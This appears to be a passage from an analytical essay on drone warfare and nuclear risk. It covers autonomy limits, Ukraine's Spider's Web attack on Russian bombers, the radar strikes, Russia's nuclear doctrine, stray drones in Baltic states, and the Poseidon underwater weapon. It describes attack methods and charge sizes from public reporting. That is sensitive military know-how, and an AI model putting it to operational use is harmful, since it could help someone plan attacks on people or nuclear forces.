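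Readers on the forum LessWrong raised practical objections to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a version of Choussat's article. Some argued that terrorists already have cheaper and simpler ways to kill people, so the drones would add little. A large attack would also cost millions of dollars and need skilled engineers and repeated tests, which are hard to hide from intelligence services. Most countries already control what crosses their borders. Defenders could concentrate their weapons near coasts and borders, since small drones have a short range.

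These replies are strong when applied to terrorists and weaker when applied to states. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, a later chapter that takes the same view, notes that sustaining swarms takes a strong industrial base. Ukraine, which is at war and has more than 200 drone makers, produces enough drones in a year to cost about 1.6 billion dollars at 400 dollars each. A government could afford that, and Choussat answers that once governments produce autonomous drones in bulk, some will reach armed groups, as Shahed-type drones have already reached the Houthis in Yemen.

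The two supporters of the argument disagree about defences. Kallenborn thinks they are the main reason swarms would deter an enemy less well than nuclear weapons do, because a threat has to be reliable and defenders can shoot, jam, net or deceive drones, or burn out their electronics. One survey he cites found 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones. Choussat thinks such defences work locally but can't cover a city, where buildings block both the defenders' view and their microwave weapons. Both may be right, since interceptors can surround an air base but can't protect every street in a city of three million. Kallenborn, too, expects civilians to be the easiest targets.

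One reader suggested that weak states would value swarms mainly as a way to threaten retaliation. In recent wars, drones have been much better at holding off attackers than at conquering territory. If weak states do value swarms mainly as a threat, the worst uses might stay as rare as nuclear ones. Choussat replied that this is not very reassuring if many more countries become able to carry out such attacks, because each regional conflict would then carry a risk of sudden mass killing.

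No army has used a swarm in this way, so the evidence consists of small tests, analogies and arithmetic. A wealthy state could probably build such a weapon within some years. Using it would be deliberate mass murder, which safeguards against error would not prevent.

### What scale settles about autonomy

A single error in an automated nuclear launch could kill millions, with no chance to correct it, which is a strong reason to forbid such automation. A drone's lower destructive power doesn't alone justify giving it unlimited autonomy. Almost every weapon is less destructive than a nuclear warhead, including anti-personnel mines, which most countries have banned despite their small charge.

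A small autonomous weapon can pose a greater risk than a large one because only the small one is suited to use by the million. In 2019 Russell joined a private meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, who considered banning only those below a certain weight and explosive charge. Such a rule would let a country keep its autonomous submarines and tanks but not a cheap drone designed to kill one person. Russell sees a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. He considers such a ban better than nothing, but fears that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that people would come to accept machines deciding whom to kill.

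Governments could address the danger more directly by limiting how many self-targeting drones one commander may release at a time, and over what area. That would cap the damage from a shared fault or a single bad order. A government bent on massacre would ignore such a limit. Outsiders would also have trouble checking it because the relevant feature exists mainly in code, a problem Kallenborn raises about full autonomy itself.

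Terminal guidance raises much less of this concern, because a pilot still has to pick each target, which limits how many attacks an army can make. A drone that navigates alone but waits for a person to approve the target it has found is also limited this way, although one person can handle more of those. The number of people stops limiting the number of attacks only when the software also chooses the targets.

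## Drone attacks that touch nuclear forces

A drone that hits the wrong truck can kill only the people near it. The harm from a drone attack on a bomber built to carry nuclear weapons, or on a radar built to detect a nuclear attack, also depends on how the other government reacts. Ukraine has attacked both with drones. Other Ukrainian drones have strayed into NATO countries, probably often because of Russian interference.

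### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The agency's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes how its agents set up a false logistics company in Chelyabinsk, Russia, bought five trucks and hired drivers. They hid 150 drones in small cabins with batteries and solar panels to keep the drones charged. Each drone carried two 800-gram charges, designed to burn through an aircraft's fuselage and explode inside.

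President Zelensky said that 117 drones took part and that planning had taken a year and a half, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Together the drones carried about 187 kg of explosive, roughly as much as four Shahed-type drones carry.

The drones had several types of communication, and pilots flew them from a control post. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, some drones lost their signal and switched to AI, which kept them on a planned route, and the warhead went off automatically on contact with a chosen target. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the aircraft. By this account, people had picked the targets, so the drones were not autonomous weapons under the US definition.

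Estimates of the damage differ widely. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) combines statements by foreign officials with analysts' study of satellite images. Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* (2025) gives the American and Russian accounts, and Arab News' *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, Germany says* (2025) gives the German account.

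| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | Most of the 41 in one statement, all of them in another |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Liang | Not given | Seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers, one An-12 cargo plane |
| A senior German officer | More than a dozen, including about 10% of the strategic bombers | Not given |
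| Russia | Unspecified number damaged | None |

Liang's figures are the most reliable because they rest on satellite images of burnt-out aircraft, not on either government's claims. Janes had counted 129 Russian bombers before the attack, so the loss of 11 is about 9%, close to the German estimate. Ukraine's figure of 41 is probably closer to the number of aircraft its drones attacked than to the number they destroyed.

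Putin told President Trump on 4 June that Moscow would have to respond, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons, but it also launches conventional cruise missiles. The German officer said the drones hit some aircraft as crews were preparing them for strikes on Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason for the attack, which Russia could recognise even though it lost part of its nuclear force.

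The weight of explosive would still be a poor measure of the risk. Nobody knows how much the operation raised the chance of nuclear war. If it raised the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by one in a million, that added risk would amount to 100 expected deaths, far more than one would expect from 187 kg of explosive aimed at parked aircraft.

More autonomy would not have prevented this risk, because Ukraine's leaders chose the targets deliberately. It could have increased the risk, since drones that resisted jamming better might have destroyed more bombers. More autonomy would also mean that a future attacker would need fewer pilots to hit more bases at once.

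### The early-warning radars

In May 2024, Ukraine attacked part of the system Russia uses to detect a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association reports that a drone attack launched on 22 May damaged at least one of two early-warning radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. A second operation targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory, but satellite images showed no damage there.

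James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studies the danger of "entangled" systems, which serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024) gives the Armavir radar as an example. The radar could probably detect the American-made ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea, so Ukraine may have attacked it to blind Russia's air defences. But it faced mostly away from Ukraine and covered only a small part of the war zone. The radar at Orsk was too far away to be any use in the war, so attacking it brought Ukraine no direct military benefit.

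Acton thought the damage did little to reduce Russia's ability to detect an attack, because other sensors provide overlapping coverage. The danger was that Russian leaders might expect attacks on more radars, or suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. A nuclear response was unlikely because it would have been disproportionate, but Russia might have put its nuclear forces on higher alert to deter further Ukrainian strikes. The first Trump administration had warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on American early-warning radars.

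The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 show why a rival should want these radars to work, since officers could check one source of warning against another. Destroying a radar would remove that check just when the attack made a real nuclear strike seem more plausible.

Ukraine also chose these radars as targets, and because they do not move, a drone needs only good navigation to reach one. Better navigation might have made the Orsk attack succeed. Drones that find their own targets would add a different danger. An army might send them to attack air-defence radars, and one could attack an early-warning radar that no commander had meant to target. Programmers could mark such sites as forbidden areas, but a drone can avoid them only if it knows its own position, and satellite spoofing or accumulated drift could give it the wrong position.

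### Drones in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Six months after the radar strikes, Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" and on their crossing the Russian border. These include aircraft, cruise missiles and "unmanned" vehicles. Harvard's Belfer Center identifies this condition as entirely new.

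Another condition, covering attacks on critical infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces", fits the radar strikes better. This was not a new threat, since Acton had noted that the previous doctrine already allowed nuclear use after conventional attacks on nuclear command and control.

Taken literally, the condition on mass launches is very broad, because it leaves "massive" undefined and does not require the attack to threaten Russia's survival. Ukraine has since sent thousands of drones across the border, many in large raids, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Spider's Web did not meet the condition because its drones took off inside Russia instead of flying across the border.

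The revised doctrine therefore seems to have changed little in practice. It describes when nuclear use becomes possible and leaves the decision to the president. Minic (2025), writing for the French institute IFRI, agrees that the doctrine lowered the threshold and describes the change as part of an effort to make Russian threats credible again, but considers the prospect of limited nuclear use "very slim".

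Restraint so far is good evidence about the risk from routine raids, because there have been so many, but weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear forces. If each of the three attacks on the bombers and the two radars had carried a 1% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 97% chance that none of them led to it.

The doctrine would matter much more if Russia automated it. A Russian president can ignore the condition about mass launches when drones raid an oil refinery. A launch system programmed with the same condition could fire in response to the raid. The imaginary Russian system that Schwartz and Horowitz described to British MPs worked much like this. Russia has shown restraint under drone attack with humans in control, so that restraint gives no reassurance about automated launch.

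### Stray drones in NATO countries

The attacks on Russia's nuclear forces were deliberate, but many drones have entered NATO countries in 2026 apparently without anyone in Ukraine intending it. Most were long-range Ukrainian drones flying to Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives the defence minister's count of 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones falling on Estonian territory. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March. The minister, Martin Herem, compared this with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia; if there were 4,000, about 1% strayed.

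On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia, the first believed to be Ukrainian that an allied jet had shot down. The next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and emptied Lithuania's parliament, according to C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026). In Latvia, a dispute over the drones led to the government's collapse. At least four drones entered the Baltic states on one night in November, and one of the warnings covered Kaunas, a city of 300,000, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

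Governments mostly blamed the drone incursions on Russia's electronic warfare. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025. The transmitters can reach up to 450 km. Ukraine apologised to the Baltic states and said Russia was deliberately diverting the drones. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said strong Russian jamming could explain the drones that reached Finnish airspace, according to The Star's *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026).

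The evidence for a deliberate diversion is weaker than Ukraine suggests. Herem also listed human and technical errors in setting routes. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that the explosion destroyed too much of the drone for Estonian prosecutors to establish where it came from, and that they closed the power-plant case. Just Security considers it possible that the intrusions were a by-product of ordinary Russian defence, since a transmitter that protects a port from drones will also mislead drones passing nearby.

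Russia denied steering the drones and accused the Baltic states of helping Ukraine attack. Its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were already at five Latvian bases and said NATO membership "will not protect" Latvia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Spy Agency Claims Ukraine Plans to Launch Drone Attacks From Latvia* (2026). Latvia denied the claim. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) reports that the three Baltic foreign ministers had said in April that they had never allowed anyone to attack Russia from their territory or airspace.

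This accusation matters for nuclear risk because, under its 2024 doctrine, Russia also directs its nuclear deterrence at states that provide their territory or airspace for aggression against it. A stray drone gives Russia a pretext to put Latvia in that category. In practice, both sides have been careful. Even when a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați in late May and wounded two people, Romania spoke only of consultations with its allies.

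Of all these cases, autonomy could have helped most with the stray drones. A drone that ignores satellite signals cannot follow a false one. C4ISRNET reports that newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofing, along with cameras and inertial sensors that hold a course without satellites. These drones will still drift, because a constant heading error of one degree puts a drone 14 km off course after 800 km, enough to cross a border near the target. Cameras also have little to track over the open sea. But drones that drift a few kilometres should cause fewer incidents than drones that an enemy can lead far off course.

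Autonomous targeting could make such incidents worse. In early May, two drones came down near an oil depot in the Latvian city of Rēzekne. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that onboard software may have mistaken the depot's tanks for the Russian ones it was programmed to find, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*. Latvian officials have no direct confirmation of this. Kyiv Post dates the crashes to 7 and 8 May, while the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) says that two drones crashed in the country on 7 May.

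If Kairišs is right, a drone without target recognition might have flown on and crashed in a field. The depot was empty, so nobody was hurt, but a full one could have burned, or the software could have picked a chemical plant. The failure requires a drone that recognises its target but is wrong about which country it is in. Engineers could reduce the danger by making the drone check its position a second way, such as map matching, before it attacks, and crash harmlessly if the two positions disagree.

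### From faster wars to automated launch

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that faster conventional wars could push a government to automate its nuclear command. That risk depends on how real the fear of sudden defeat is.

Spider's Web gives this fear some basis. The drones struck in three time zones at once, launched from trucks so close to the runways that defenders had almost no warning. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told a conference the next day that the United States might wonder what it would do if attacked in the same way. A country that kept most of its nuclear weapons on bombers at a few bases would have good reason to worry.

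Russia lost about a tenth of its bombers to drone attacks but none of its submarines or missile silos, and a 1.6 kg charge is harmless to a silo. Drones in Ukraine have made sudden defeat less likely in one respect, because an army can't overrun a country in days if it can't move across a zone full of them.

Fear of losing a conventional war can nevertheless raise the risk of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. They also suggest that a country losing a conventional war might automate its nuclear forces as a gamble, to frighten its enemy into stopping. If so, the most dangerous drones may be those that decide a conventional battle, rather than those that attack bombers or radars.

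Conventional and nuclear forces are also connected through shared computers. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) describes a Pentagon project to combine data from all kinds of sensors and send it quickly to combat units. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this conventional system and the nuclear command system were "intertwined", though some nuclear parts would stay separate. Klare fears that data from a conventional battle could raise the computers' estimate of a nuclear threat. In the worst case, Russian, Chinese and American systems would each react to the others' precautions, causing a "flash war" like the 2010 stock market flash crash.

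A drone raid could contribute to such a spiral, since software might detect many objects heading for a bomber base without identifying them as drones that carry only 1.6 kg each. This has not happened, and Klare presents it as a possibility. Separating conventional and nuclear sensors would reduce the danger, but it is expensive and would not help where the same aircraft carries both conventional and nuclear missiles.

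### Poseidon, a drone with a nuclear warhead

Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing, has a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, so it belongs on both sides of Schwartz and Horowitz's comparison. They mention such underwater drones among Russia's new ways of getting around missile defences. Their claim about risk covers only conventionally armed drones, so Poseidon doesn't contradict it, but it does show how much the claim depends on that restriction.

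Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a vehicle deep underwater has to navigate by itself even when no enemy is jamming it. The case for autonomy is therefore stronger for Poseidon than for any FPV drone, but the argument that failures would be small doesn't apply to it.

Poseidon's launch need not be automated. A president could order it, and the vehicle would then only have to navigate to a fixed target. This would comply with every promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because those promises apply only until someone gives the order. A ballistic missile also cannot be recalled after launch, but its flight lasts only about half an hour. At 100 km/h, an underwater vehicle would need 60 hours to travel 6,000 km. In that time, a government could discover that the warning was false, or agree to a ceasefire, and be unable to send the weapon new orders. Russia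 has not explained whether it could contact Poseidon after launch.

In the ChinaTalk discussion, McGuire said that American officials had long worried about accidental use of Poseidon and about escalation. McGuire would support a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, since they may add little to what missiles and crewed aircraft can already do. Vaddi was less sure such a rule would last. A president might approve a whole plan of attack, which autonomous vehicles already in the region would carry out without separate approval for each strike. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but Vaddi thought people might see benefits in it in 30 years.

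Such a rule would need to cover recall as well as launch, for instance by requiring any uncrewed nuclear weapon to surface for orders or disarm itself after a set time. Other countries would have trouble verifying compliance, and also telling a nuclear underwater drone from a conventional one by sound alone. A navy that detected an unknown vehicle heading for one of its ports might therefore have to guess which kind it was.
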